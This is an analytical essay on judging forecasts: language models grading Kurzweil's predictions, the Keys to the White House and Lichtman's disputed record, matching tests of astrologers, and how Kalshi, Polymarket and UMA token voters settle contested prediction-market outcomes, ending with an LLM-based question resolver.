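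The models were inconsistent in how many predictions they found. GPT-4o extracted between 6 and 17 from the same article, even with its settings fixed to make the output as repeatable as possible. The newer o1 extracted between 12 and 17. People who counted the predictions in Kurzweil's book had the same problem, arriving at totals of 108, 147 and 172, and the models had no better way to determine how many predictions a text contains.

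In the run that Spicer reports, the model's list matched 10 of Arb's 14 predictions, and 7 of those 10 got the same score, so half of the 14 were both matched and scored the same. Spicer suspects that the model left out two predictions about birth rates because he had asked only for technology, and that it merged two about space with similar ones. With only 10 scored predictions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of agreement on scores runs from about 35% to 93%.

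Where the scores differed, the model usually graded more harshly than Arb. Spicer adjusted his instructions several times to bring its scores closer to Arb's, and he expects more examples would raise the agreement to around 90%. The program would then imitate Arb's graders, including their leniency toward near misses. If he had tuned it on Luu's grades, it would presumably have learned to fail most of the same predictions. A model tuned on either set of grades could still be useful for comparing many writers, since it would apply one standard to all of them, provided it found the same predictions each time it processed a text.

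## Testing methods whose rules need interpretation

Kurzweil's graders had to interpret his words after the deadline passed. Some methods need interpretation earlier, because a practitioner has to use judgment to get a forecast from their written rules. A historian has to decide whether a president's term included a "major" scandal, and an astrologer has to decide what a birth chart implies about someone's character. When such a forecast is judged correct, the rule may be the reason, but the practitioner may also have known enough to make the same forecast without it, or someone may have reinterpreted the forecast afterwards to fit the outcome.

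The Keys to the White House, a system for forecasting US presidential elections, has raised all of these doubts. The historian Allan Lichtman developed it in 1981 with the Russian seismologist Vladimir Keilis-Borok, using the elections from 1860 to 1980. They assumed that people vote based on how well the party in the White House has governed and that campaigns hardly matter.

Lichtman explained the rule before the 2016 election in History News Network's *Assuming History's a Good Guide, Trump's Going to Win*. The system has thirteen statements, or keys, and each true one favours the party in power. It predicts that this party will lose if six or more keys are false and win otherwise. The table shows Lichtman's answers in September 2016, when the Democrats held the White House. They come from *Historian’s Prediction*, published by American University, where he teaches.

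| Key | Statement about the party in power | September 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mandate | It has more House seats than after the previous midterms | False |
| 2. Contest | Nobody seriously contested its nomination | Undetermined |
| 3. Incumbency | Its candidate is the sitting president | False |
| 4. Third party | There is no significant third-party or independent campaign | False |
| 5. Short-term economy | There is no recession during the campaign | True |
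| 6. Long-term economy | Growth per head at least matches the average of the last two terms | True |
| 7. Policy change | It has made major changes in national policy | False |
| 8. Social unrest | There has been no sustained unrest | True |
| 9. Scandal | It has had no major scandal | True |
| 10. Foreign failure | It has had no major foreign or military failure | True |
| 11. Foreign success | It has had a major foreign or military success | False |
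| 12. Incumbent charisma | Its candidate is charismatic or a national hero | False |
| 13. Challenger charisma | The challenger is neither | True |

INFORMS's *Keys to the White House* (2020), from a professional society for operations research, explains that the procedure for selecting the keys came from earthquake prediction. It starts with the variable that best separates wins from losses for the party in power, then adds others until the next one would contribute little. Lichtman counted all the keys equally because people could argue at every election about whether weights had distorted the result. Equal counting avoids that argument, but it also means that a doubtful judgment about charisma counts as much as a recession.

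### When the settled keys decide the forecast

Two election modellers who graduated from American University published the most detailed criticism of the system in 2024, in The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman is Famous for Correctly Predicting the 2016 Election*. They consider only four keys objective (mandate, incumbency and the two economic keys) and think the other nine require judgment.

Suppose that *f* of the settled keys are false and *d* keys are still open to judgment. Depending on how someone answers the open keys, the total number of false keys can be anything from *f* to *f* + *d*. The forecast is therefore fixed only if

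$$f\ge 6 \quad\text{(the party in power loses)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad f+d\le 5 \quad\text{(it wins)}$$

Because there are four objective keys and nine judged ones, *f* can't exceed 4 and *f* + *d* can't be less than 9. Neither condition can be met, so the objective keys never decide the forecast on their own. More generally, the settled keys can't guarantee a win for the party in power if more than five keys are open, or a loss if more than seven are.

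In 2016 two of the four objective keys were false, so the method would forecast a Democratic loss if at least four of the nine judged keys were also false. Of the 512 ways to answer the nine judged keys, 130 forecast a win for Hillary Clinton and 382 a win for Donald Trump. These counts only show how much the objective keys leave undecided. They don't measure how much freedom a sensible reader has, because many of the combinations would be absurd.

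A key can also be open because the facts aren't known yet. According to INFORMS's *Who holds the keys to the White House?* (2016), Lichtman called that year's election inconclusive as of May, with three keys undetermined. Under the formula, three, four or five of the other ten keys must have been false, since any other number would have settled the forecast.

### How far the definitions narrow the choice

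Lichtman has written definitions for the keys that require judgment, and he says that decisions must be consistent from one election to the next. He counts a party's nomination as uncontested if the nominee wins at least two-thirds of the delegates on the first ballot. A third-party campaign is significant if it wins 5% of the vote, and before the election he estimates its share by halving the candidate's best poll figure. INFORMS reports that, to count, a policy change has to be on the scale of the New Deal or Ronald Reagan's first term. Charisma requires a near consensus, so Trump, who excited about 40% of the electorate, didn't qualify in 2016 or 2020.

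These definitions rule out many answers, but The Postrider lists decisions that they don't clearly settle. Barack Obama counted as charismatic in 2008 but not in 2012, and Bill Clinton never did, because of his alleged womanising. Obama's stimulus and health care law counted as a major policy change, but Clinton's welfare reform and George W. Bush's education law did not. A reader could defend each of these decisions or its opposite, and might be tempted to choose whichever one fits the polls. The statistician Nate Silver made this objection in 2011, pointing out that Lichtman could call a candidate charismatic once the candidate was already ahead.

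Even one of the four "objective" keys can depend on judgment. The short-term economy key is false if the public widely believes the country is in recession, whatever the official figures show. *The Lichtman Perception Paradox*, a blog post by the mathematician eigentaylor, quotes Lichtman's explanation for counting the key as false in 1992. The recession seemed to be over, but its end had not been officially declared, and 75% to 80% of the public thought it was continuing. The definition allows this, but someone still has to decide how widespread the belief must be.

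Lichtman has replied that even economic statistics involve decisions, such as what to count as economic activity. The Postrider accepts this and agrees that forecasters shouldn't ignore things that are hard to measure. Lichtman also argues in his books that once a reader has answered all thirteen questions, the system gives a definite forecast, which then tests the answers. He is right, and this makes the keys easier to check than most political commentary. But a failed forecast doesn't by itself show whether the rule was wrong or the reader misjudged a key.

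The 2016 election shows how much the definitions help. In his article for History News Network, Lichtman described the contest and social unrest keys as close calls, and said that the third-party and foreign success keys might still change. If those four keys are treated as open, four others are settled as false, so the total number of false keys could be anywhere from four to eight. Bernie Sanders had won about 40% of the Democratic delegates, so Clinton fell short of the two-thirds that the contest key requires. Applying that definition strictly makes the key false and narrows the range to five to eight. The Democrats would then have needed all three remaining keys. Three open keys leave much less room for judgment than nine would, but the forecast is still undecided.

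Lichtman left the contest key undetermined because Sanders had endorsed Clinton before the convention. The Postrider objects that Clinton's shortfall under the two-thirds rule had already made the key false. In a reply on the site, Lichtman says he never claimed that the endorsement cancelled the shortfall, and that he had stated the threshold in his 2016 book. He is right that he never coded the key as true, but a strict reader of his definition would have coded it as false.

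### The popular vote or the presidency

Americans choose their president through the Electoral College, in which most states give all their electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state. A candidate can therefore win the most votes nationally and lose the election, as Al Gore did in 2000 and Hillary Clinton did in 2016. Lichtman forecast a win for Gore in 2000 and for Trump in 2016, and he counts both forecasts as correct. The table shows how his eleven forecasts from 1984 to 2024 score under three criteria.

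| What the keys forecast | 2000 | 2016 | 2024 | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The popular vote | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 |
| The presidency | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 |
| The popular vote until 2012, then the presidency | Right | Right | Wrong | 10 |

Lichtman's record is nine out of eleven if either criterion is applied throughout, and ten if the criterion changed between 2012 and 2016. Someone tossing a coin would get at least nine right 3.3% of the time and at least ten right 0.6% of the time. The change would be legitimate if he had announced it before the 2016 election, so the dispute is mainly about when he announced it.

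Lichtman's claim about 2000 has good support. In books published in 1990 and 1996, he had already explained that the keys track the popular vote, although in his paper forecasting Gore's victory he said only that the Democrats would keep the White House. He also argues that Gore should have won the presidency. In a 2001 report to the US Commission on Civil Rights, he found that Florida had rejected a disproportionate number of Black voters' ballots. This is a serious argument about what should have happened, but the forecast was still wrong if the criterion is who became president.

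The evidence for a change before the 2016 election is much weaker. The edition of Lichtman's book published that May said the keys predict only the popular vote, and his October article in the journal *Social Education* repeated that they predict the popular vote and not the state-by-state tally. The Forward's *Professor With 8-Election Winning Streak Predicts Donald Trump Win*, published before the election, also described his forecast as a popular-vote win for Trump. Four days after the election, *These 13 sentences led a professor to predict Trump's win* (Segal, 2016) reported that Lichtman had forecast a Trump victory in both the popular vote and the state-by-state tally.

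In his reply, Lichtman points to a *Washington Post* interview from 23 September 2016, in which he said that Trump would win and didn't mention the popular vote. He explains that Democrats had begun to win millions of extra votes in California and New York that don't help them in the Electoral College, so the popular vote was no longer a useful guide to the winner. He also lists political scientists who credited him with calling Trump's victory, and notes that another forecaster, Helmut Norpoth, made a similar change.

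The October article remained a problem for this account. Lichtman said in 2024 that he had completed it before making his final forecast. According to The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman Says He Changed What the 13 Keys Predicted for 2016*, the interview took place on 21 September, and an editor at *Social Education* said Lichtman submitted the article the next day and made final edits to the proofs on 3 October. Lichtman responded that the article was complete before he submitted it and that any later edits were not substantive. When the site asked the editor again, she deferred to his records but didn't withdraw the dates.

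Lichtman had partly conceded the point four years earlier. In iMediaEthics' *Did Professor Allan Lichtman correctly “predict” the winner*, the writer David Moore asked him when he had first announced the change, and Lichtman cited an interview from 18 November 2016, ten days after the election. In a response on the same page, Lichtman agreed that he should have explained before the election why he was forecasting only the winner. He maintained that he had changed his interpretation of the model, not the model itself, and that explaining the change after the election didn't prove he had made it then.

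Lichtman could have changed his mind privately in September, and no published document can rule that out. But readers can't check a forecast against a private change. If Trump had won the popular vote and lost the presidency, Lichtman could have cited the October article to claim success. Readers had no way to know that this result would count as a failure, so the fairest score for 2016 uses the criterion in print at the time. By that criterion, the forecast was wrong. Lichtman still deserves some credit, which The Postrider gives him, for publicly forecasting a Trump win when most forecasters expected Clinton to become president.

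### Recoding a key after the election

The 2016 forecast also depended on a key that did not turn out as Lichtman expected. INFORMS reports that in midsummer the keys pointed to Clinton. By mid-September the Libertarian candidate Gary Johnson was polling above 10%, so Lichtman counted the third-party key against the Democrats and forecast a Trump win. Shortly before the vote, American University's *Presidential Predictions* reported his warning that the result could tilt towards the Democrats if Johnson fell below 5%. Johnson finished below 5%, so the key was true under Lichtman's definition.

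| Third-party key | Contest key | False keys | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, as Lichtman expected | True | 6 | Trump |
| False, as Lichtman expected | False | 7 | Trump |
| True, as the votes showed | True | 5 | Clinton |
| True, as the votes showed | False | 6 | Trump |

INFORMS concludes from the corrected third-party key that the old version of the model correctly predicted Clinton's popular-vote win. Lichtman instead says that the contest key turned against Clinton, which brings the total back to six and preserves the forecast of a Trump win. Each coding matches one of the two election results, but neither can count as a forecast because both came after the vote. The September coding came before the vote and can count, although its success in picking the president depended partly on a mistaken expectation about Johnson.

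Lichtman had also warned that Trump was so unusual that he might lose despite the forecast. Such a warning can be sensible, but he gave no probability. If Clinton had become president, he could have used the warning to explain why his forecast was wrong, and nobody could have calculated how much it should affect his score.

### The 2024 forecast

In September 2024, Lichtman predicted that Kamala Harris would win, and Marino (2024), in *Five reasons why Allan Lichtman ’67 is predicting a Harris victory*, reported the same forecast on 29 October. Botros (2024), in *Election ‘Nostradamus’ says October surprise is a myth and backs Harris prediction*, reported that Lichtman still stood by it the day before the election. Trump won both the popular vote and the presidency, so the forecast was wrong under either of the disputed criteria.

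Lichtman admitted that he had been wrong. Scripps News reports that he blamed the Democrats' public attacks on President Joe Biden, which he considered unprecedented, rather than the keys. He also said that nobody should rush to change a model after a single failure. In FOX 5 DC's *Allan Lichtman made the wrong presidential prediction in 2024*, he said that the keys rely on a rational, pragmatic electorate and that misinformation had undermined this assumption.

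Lichtman is right that one failure doesn't show a method to be useless. A method that is right 90% of the time will miss at least one of eleven elections 69% of the time. But if misinformation can change how people vote, as his explanation implies, a reader has to know when to code a key by what voters believe and when to code it by the facts. eigentaylor argues that the keys worked for so long because voters' beliefs usually matched the facts. The Postrider had warned before the election that the short-term economy key could depend on this choice, because many voters had a poor opinion of the economy.

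### Separating the rule from the reader

Early forecasts offer some protection against the risk that the person interpreting the rules is following the polls. Three such forecasts are the most impressive in Lichtman's record. He says he called Reagan's re-election in April 1982, when the president's approval rating was 43%, and Obama's in March 2010, when his was 48%. He also forecast George H. W. Bush's win in 1988 while Bush was far behind in the polls.

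An early forecast, however, requires predicting some of the keys themselves. In March 2010 no one could know whether there would be a recession in the autumn of 2012. The forecaster had to predict that, or be confident enough about the other keys that it wouldn't matter. So when an early forecast succeeds, the polls are less likely to be the reason, but we still can't tell whether the success came from the rule or from Lichtman's political knowledge.

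Counting hits is also a crude measure, because some elections are much harder to predict than others. *Keys to the White House*, by PollyVote, a group that compares election forecasts, quotes Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, who argue that landslides are easy to predict and that predicting the winner of a near tie deserves no more credit than predicting a coin toss. A better test uses the number of true keys to forecast the incumbent party's share of the vote. PollyVote reports that a regression that does this, proposed by Armstrong and Cuzán in 2006, had an average error of about two percentage points. This suggests that Lichtman's codings contain useful information, but the regression uses elections back to 1860, and Lichtman coded the older ones knowing who had won.

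Blind coding would remove that advantage. Several people who had no part in designing the method would each code the keys from the written definitions, without knowing the outcome or one another's answers. This is hard to do for past American elections because anyone qualified to judge the events of 1932 knows that Herbert Hoover lost. A practical solution is for people to code the current term and publish their dated answers before the vote.

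A coder who has already counted five false keys knows that the next one will decide the forecast. The organiser could prevent this by giving each coder only two or three keys, and could settle disagreements by majority vote. The organiser could also ask a separate, equally knowledgeable group to forecast the winner without the keys. If the keys did no better than this group over many elections, the coders' knowledge would be enough to explain the keys' success. Because presidential elections come only every four years, this comparison would take decades.

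One election would be enough to measure how far the coders agree. Suppose a second coder agrees with Lichtman on the four objective keys but has an independent 10% chance of differing from him on each judged key. If the undetermined contest key counts as true, Lichtman had six false keys in September 2016, and the second coder would reach the opposite forecast about 22% of the time. In 2020 he had seven false keys, and the second coder would do so only about 3% of the time. The same rate of disagreement changes the forecast much more often when the number of false keys is close to the threshold.

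### The Barnum effect

Astrologers can also cite their clients, who often say that a reading describes them well. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer showed why this is a poor test. He gave 39 students a personality questionnaire and later handed each what looked like an individual assessment. All the students received the same text, taken largely from an astrology book. They rated its accuracy at 4.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5.

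People accept a general description as a good account of themselves when they believe that someone wrote it for them. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. If each statement in a ten-statement reading is true of 80% of people, an average of eight will be true of a client chosen at random. All the statements may reasonably describe a client without showing how that client differs from anyone else.

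Clients also help interpret an astrologer's reading. Someone told that he is "sociable but sometimes reserved" can think of a party where he talked to everyone and another where he stood in the corner. A fair test must therefore check whether people can distinguish their own reading from other people's, or whether the astrologer can match charts to the people they belong to.

### Two matching tests of astrologers

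In a matching test, the practitioner pairs readings with people, and only one answer in each set is correct. With three choices, guessing succeeds a third of the time. The practitioner can interpret the rules however she likes before answering, but nobody can reinterpret a wrong answer as correct afterwards.

The physicist Shawn Carlson reported a test of this kind in *A Double-blind Test of Astrology* (*Nature*, 1985). He consulted astrologers about the design, and 28 took part. In one half of the experiment, they wrote readings from volunteers' birth charts, and each volunteer tried to pick out their own from a set of three. The volunteers chose correctly about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. But they also had trouble recognising their own results on a standard personality questionnaire, so they may have been poor judges of descriptions of themselves.

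In the other half, the astrologers received a birth chart and three personality profiles from that questionnaire, and ranked the profiles by how well they fitted the chart. They had expected to put the right profile first at least half the time. They did so for 40 of the 116 charts, or 34%. If their true success rate were 50%, a result this low would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 43%, so the test is strong evidence against the skill the astrologers had claimed but can't exclude a small effect.

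The psychologist Suitbert Ertel reanalysed Carlson's data in 2009. The astrologers had ranked the right profile second 46 times and third only 30 times. They had therefore ranked it first or second in 74% of cases, compared with the 67% expected by chance. Guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time. Ertel also found a slight advantage in the scores the astrologers had given each profile. He concluded that the results didn't establish astrology but that Carlson's negative verdict was untenable.

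Ertel's reanalysis is a reasonable objection to treating the experiment as proof that astrologers have no ability, but it is weak evidence that they have any. He analysed the rankings long after the results were known, and nearly all of the advantage comes from second choices. An astrologer who could see a real connection should also have put the right profile first more often. Other critics have objected to the questionnaire, since astrologers don't normally work with psychological scales and may have misunderstood the profiles.

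Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs studies and tools on reasoning, avoided this last problem in a 2024 test. It gave 152 astrologers twelve people's answers to questions about their lives and characters, including some questions that astrologers had suggested. For each person, the astrologers had to choose the real birth chart from a set of five, with a prize for getting at least eleven right. Guessing would give an average of 2.4 correct answers out of twelve. The astrologers averaged about 2.5, and none got more than five right, though many believed they had done better.

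With so many astrologers, this test could detect a much smaller skill than Carlson's could. Treating the answers as independent gives a 95% interval for the success rate of about 19% to 23%, compared with 20% for guessing. The real uncertainty is larger, because the test used only twelve people and some of them may have been unusually hard to match. The astrologers also agreed with each other only slightly more often than if they had chosen at random. This suggests that the rules of astrology leave most of the interpretation to the astrologer, since people applying the same rules to the same charts would otherwise have made similar choices.

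Defenders of astrology can reply that a written test doesn't reflect how astrologers work, because a consultation involves a conversation. That may be true, but an astrologer also learns a great deal from a client's answers and reactions, even without the chart. A test that allowed conversation would need a comparison group of equally perceptive people who talked to the same clients but received false charts.

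A failed matching test shows that the practitioners tested couldn't extract enough information from the material they were given to beat guessing by more than the margin of error. It doesn't show that birth dates are unrelated to personality, or that no other practitioner could succeed. A successful test may not be evidence for astrology either, because a birth chart reveals a person's age. Unless the other charts belonged to people of about the same age, an astrologer could match an older person's chart to someone with grandchildren without using any astrology.

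## Who decides whether the predicted event happened

Unlike a matching test, a question about the future has no answer key at the start, so someone has to rule afterwards on whether the event happened. On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the ruling decides both whose forecast was right and who gets paid.

### Five kinds of judge

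| Who rules | On what text | Appeal | Stake in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question's author | Their own wording and their memory of what they meant | Persuading the author | May have forecast on the question |
| Platform staff or a council (Metaculus) | The published criteria | Asking the staff to look again | Reputation |
| The exchange (Kalshi) | Its own rulebook, which includes a discretion clause | A complaint to the regulator, or a lawsuit | Reputation and future business |
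| Token holders (UMA, for Polymarket) | The market's rules and Polymarket's clarifications | Two challenges before the vote, almost none after it | Voters may have bet on the question |
| Language models | The criteria and whatever they find online | Only what the organiser provides | No money, but they may share errors with the forecasters they grade |

A question's author knows better than anyone what he meant by it, so he may not notice that his wording is unclear to other people.

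Metaculus tries to leave its staff little to decide. Its advice to question writers, which Gil quotes, is to define terms, give examples, plan for edge cases and say what happens if a data source stops publishing. This is harder for longer-running questions, because there is more time for something unexpected to happen.

Polymarket's procedure has the most steps. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to dispute it. According to Polymarket's documentation, a disputer posts the same amount and triggers a second proposal. If someone disputes that one too, the question goes to holders of tokens issued by UMA, an outside service. They debate on the chat platform Discord for a day or two and then have about 48 hours to vote. Each token carries one vote, and voters in the minority lose part of their stake to those in the majority.

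According to the documentation, anyone can propose an outcome. But The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reported a change that would restrict proposals to approved users. This should reduce careless proposals, though it doesn't affect who votes on disputes that reach the final stage.

### The letter and the intent of a question

Every judge has to decide how much weight to give the question writer's intent. Suppose a question asks whether a particular gun-control bill, H.R. 2280, will get 51 votes in the US Senate. This is easy to check, but the answer is "no" if Congress passes the same text as part of a larger bill instead. The question could instead ask whether Congress will enact "a bill such as H.R. 2280". That is closer to what most readers want to know, but someone must then decide how similar the new law has to be.

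Accountants face the same choice. American accounting standards rely more on detailed rules, and international standards more on principles. Detailed rules make rulings predictable, but people find loopholes, and each new situation needs another rule. Principles cover new situations, but they only work if people trust whoever applies them, just as rules only work if people trust whoever writes them.

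A few principles can help a judge combine the two approaches:

- The question should state its purpose. If the wording is unclear, the judge should choose the reading that fits the purpose, but clear wording should stand even when the result is disappointing.
- The judge should rule on the event itself rather than on how someone reported it. If a named source closes and recommends a replacement, the judge should use the replacement.
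- The judge should not strain the text to find a meaning that nobody intended.

One objection is that people disagree about which wording is clear. A question can seem unambiguous to its author and most readers but still confuse a careful forecaster, so deciding when intent matters also takes judgment. Another objection is that flexible rulings suit small groups who think alike, not thousands of strangers betting against each other. Some forecasters would accept a slightly wrong question in exchange for a predictable ruling.

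The principles can also conflict. In the North Korean missile contract, the wording clearly required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, so the first principle supports the exchange's verdict of "false". But the missile did fly, so the second supports "true".

A gap between a question's wording and its intent can hurt either the forecasters or the person who asked it. If forecasters anticipate the gap, Gil explains, they forecast the literal criterion and the asker learns about the wrong thing. If they don't, the asker gets useful forecasts, but the forecasters lose points or money on a verdict they had no reason to expect. Gil thinks this happened with the missile.

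Some questions can be settled without judgment. Polymarket runs markets on whether the price of bitcoin will rise during a given hour, and settles them by comparing two average prices from a fixed data feed, with a tie counting as a rise. This works because traders want to forecast the price itself, whereas there is no equivalent number for a war or a concert.

### Cardi B at the Super Bowl

The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. She danced and mouthed lyrics in the background, but had no microphone and didn't audibly sing. People had traded about $47 million of contracts on Kalshi and more than $10 million on Polymarket over who would perform. The law firm Steptoe compared how the two exchanges resolved the question.

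Polymarket ruled that she had performed, because she appeared live and in person. Kalshi's rulebook excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments", which seems to favour "No". But Kalshi found it unclear whether she had sung, and it used a clause that gives it sole discretion over ambiguities the rules don't address. It settled the market at the last traded price, paying 26 cents for each "Yes" contract and 74 cents for each "No".

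The exchanges had different rules, so their different results don't show that either one misread its rules. Kalshi had anticipated a guest who only danced, but it still had to decide whether someone mouthing lyrics without a microphone was singing, which no definition of "perform" could settle.

Under Kalshi's settlement, someone who had bought "Yes" at 10 cents made 16 cents on each contract, and someone who had bought it at 60 cents lost 34. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) described the settlement as essentially a refund, but a refund would have given traders back what they had paid. One "Yes" trader complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates Kalshi, and asked for about $3,700. The CFTC said that exchanges write their own rulebooks.

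A forecaster who gave Cardi B a 90% chance of performing would get a Brier score of 0.01 if the outcome was "Yes", as Polymarket ruled, 0.81 if it was "No", and 0.41 if it was set at 0.26 to match Kalshi's payout. Kalshi's method is a reasonable way to divide money, but it can't show whether the market was accurate, because it uses the last price as the outcome. That price therefore gets a perfect score whatever happened on stage.

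### Ceasefires and a "permanent" peace

Bets on wars lead to the same kind of dispute, with more money at stake. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (April 2026) reported more than $170 million of trading on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran, followed by arguments over how to settle the bets.

Another market that spring asked whether Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, would reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a May 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation republished by Mint, describes a Canadian who had bet $567 against a deal. He argued that a truce with the government was not a truce with Hezbollah. UMA's voters disagreed, with 87% of the tokens in favour of counting the truce.

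His reading fits the question's literal wording, which named Hezbollah. The majority's reading makes sense if the truce covered Hezbollah's fighters and traders wanted to know whether the two sides would stop fighting. Neither reading is absurd, so the lopsided vote is poor evidence that the question was clear.

The United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but Polymarket's contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. The dispute in June was over that word. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported the dispute on 15 June and said that nine token holders controlled half the voting power.

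An interim agreement doesn't sound permanent, so the plain wording favours "No". But nobody can tell by a deadline whether a peace is permanent. The judge can only check whether the two sides have promised to stop fighting for good, and an interim agreement could contain that promise. A better criterion would have required specific words in the agreement or a set number of days without an attack.

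### Whether Strategy sold bitcoin in time

Polymarket users bet on whether Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any of its more than 840,000 bitcoin by 31 May 2026. The company sold 32 between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million and disclosed this in a regulatory filing on 1 June. Everyone agreed that it had sold in time, but they disagreed about whether a sale counted if nobody outside the company could confirm it until the day after the deadline.

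The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) describes how people disputed two proposals to resolve the market as "No", which sent the question to a vote. Polymarket told voters that nothing from the company, public transaction records or credible reporting had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe, and that later confirmation didn't qualify. Traders who disagreed replied that the question was about when the company sold.

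Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) lists the voters' options. They could choose "No" if they thought the announcement had to come in time, "Yes" if they thought only the sale did, or "Too Early" if they found the rules too vague. The facts were settled, so the vote was about how to read the question.

Polymarket's position has a practical basis. Without some deadline for evidence, a market on a secret sale might never close, because a company could reveal the sale years later. But the contract could have set a later deadline for evidence than for the sale itself, for example by covering sales made by 31 May and disclosed by 30 June. As Polymarket read the contract, a sale on the last evening of May counted only if someone confirmed it within hours, so traders were partly forecasting when the company would disclose a sale.

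Timing also weakens Polymarket's case. Frances (2026) reports in *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet* that Polymarket added the note about late confirmation only after the dispute had begun, when most of the trading was over. Polymarket calls such notes clarifications, but this one settled the point in dispute. The event-based reading is more natural for a question about whether a company "sells" something by a date, so a trader who relied on it has a fair complaint.

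Two other contracts asked the same question with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December, and both resolved "Yes" without a dispute. These outcomes don't support either side, because the sale and the filing both came before those deadlines.

After the filing, everyone knew that the company had sold bitcoin, but "Yes" contracts for May still traded at 12 cents. The price now reflected only how traders expected the voters to decide. It fell below one cent during the vote.

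### Voters who have bet on the question

Many traders distrust these votes because nothing stops token holders from voting on questions they have bet on. The *Journal* compared Polymarket's trading data with the public records of UMA votes and linked at least 60% of active voters over the previous year to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes.

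Betmoar, a trading tool for Polymarket users, counted more than 1,150 disputes between January and May 2026, more than in all of 2025. Polymarket answers that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote. That percentage leaves out some disputes, because a first dispute leads only to a new proposal. It also doesn't measure the money involved, because a contract with a few hundred dollars of trading counts as much as the $345 million Iran market.

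Polymarket also argues that a vote spreads authority across many people instead of giving it to one. Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, says it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation and blames the complaints on traders who lost money. The *Journal*'s figures don't prove manipulation, because they count any bet by any voter, however small, and a voter with a bet may have voted honestly or made no difference to the result.

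One voter admitted that he routinely bet on contracts while voting on them, and he defended the practice. He sat on the committee of UMA.rocks, a startup that votes on behalf of other token holders and accounted for 8% of votes in recent disputes. He said that voters with no money at stake spend "five minutes max" on a dispute, while people like him have a reason to find the best answer. UMA.rocks dismissed him in April over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denies.

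He is probably right about effort. But a trader who has bet on "Yes" has a reason to look for arguments for "Yes", and his extra research may only make him more persuasive. Paying voters for careful work and barring them from betting on the question would provide the effort without the conflict of interest, although a ban would be hard to enforce while most voters are anonymous.

UMA says its penalty for minority votes pushes voters toward the correct outcome. The penalty does this when the answer is obvious, because each voter expects the others to see it. In a close case, the safest vote is the one the largest token holders seem likely to choose, even if the voter thinks that choice is wrong. Agreement among UMA voters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among judges who work alone. The 87% vote on Hezbollah could reflect a shared reading of the rules, a shared guess about the majority,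 or both.

### Who has the last word

Polymarket sometimes disagrees with the UMA voters it relies on. A 2024 market was about whether a "preponderance of evidence" suggested that Donald Trump's son Barron had helped create a cryptocurrency called DJT. The voters chose "No". The Block's *Polymarket contradicts UMA's resolution on Barron Trump's involvement with DJT token* reported that Polymarket publicly called the ruling wrong. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told DL News that the question was ambiguous and that voters had considered "No" the least bad answer.

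Polymarket now usually steps in earlier. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket and UMA* explains that the company issues clarifications before or during a dispute and that voters usually treat them as authoritative. This makes the result easier to predict, but it also lets the company largely decide cases that token holders formally rule on. A trader who loses because of a clarification may have nobody to appeal to, since the company disclaims responsibility for disputes in its terms of use.

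Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" in March 2026 and promised improvements without giving details. TodayOnChain's *Polymarket just revealed a 'full exchange upgrade' to take control* summarises a report that the company might use its own planned token to bring disputes in-house. Polymarket's separate platform for American customers already operates without UMA.

Most trading has also moved to exchanges that rule on their own contracts. CryptoPotato's *Polymarket Lays Off Employees and Ends Contractor Deals* (2026) puts trading on all prediction markets at $194 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Kalshi handled $142 billion and Polymarket's international platform $17 billion, so UMA's voters had the final say on only about 9% of trading. The CFTC has begun to look more closely at these exchanges, but not at how they settle disputes. IBTimes UK's *Trump's CFTC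 Probes Kalshi and Polymarket While Defending Prediction Markets* reports that by November the agency had been investigating for months whether Kalshi properly notified regulators of new contracts.

### Language models as judges

A program that resolves questions has no bets on the outcome and costs little per question. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested one at the company FutureSearch in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. In autumn 2025, their system wrote 1,499 questions, mostly about politics, economics and world events, with deadlines before the end of the year. It resolved them in January 2026.

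Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and ruled on each question. When they disagreed, a fourth agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided. The three disagreed on 131 questions, about 9%, and the fourth sided with the majority, where there was one, in 74% of those cases. Overall, 436 questions resolved "Yes" and 1,058 "No", and the system annulled five.

An experienced forecaster then checked 100 of the questions, chosen at random, and found four errors. Two verdicts were wrong, one in each direction. The system should have annulled the other two questions because the sources their criteria required had no data. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Checking by hand took 13 minutes per question, so one person would have needed about 325 hours to check the full set.

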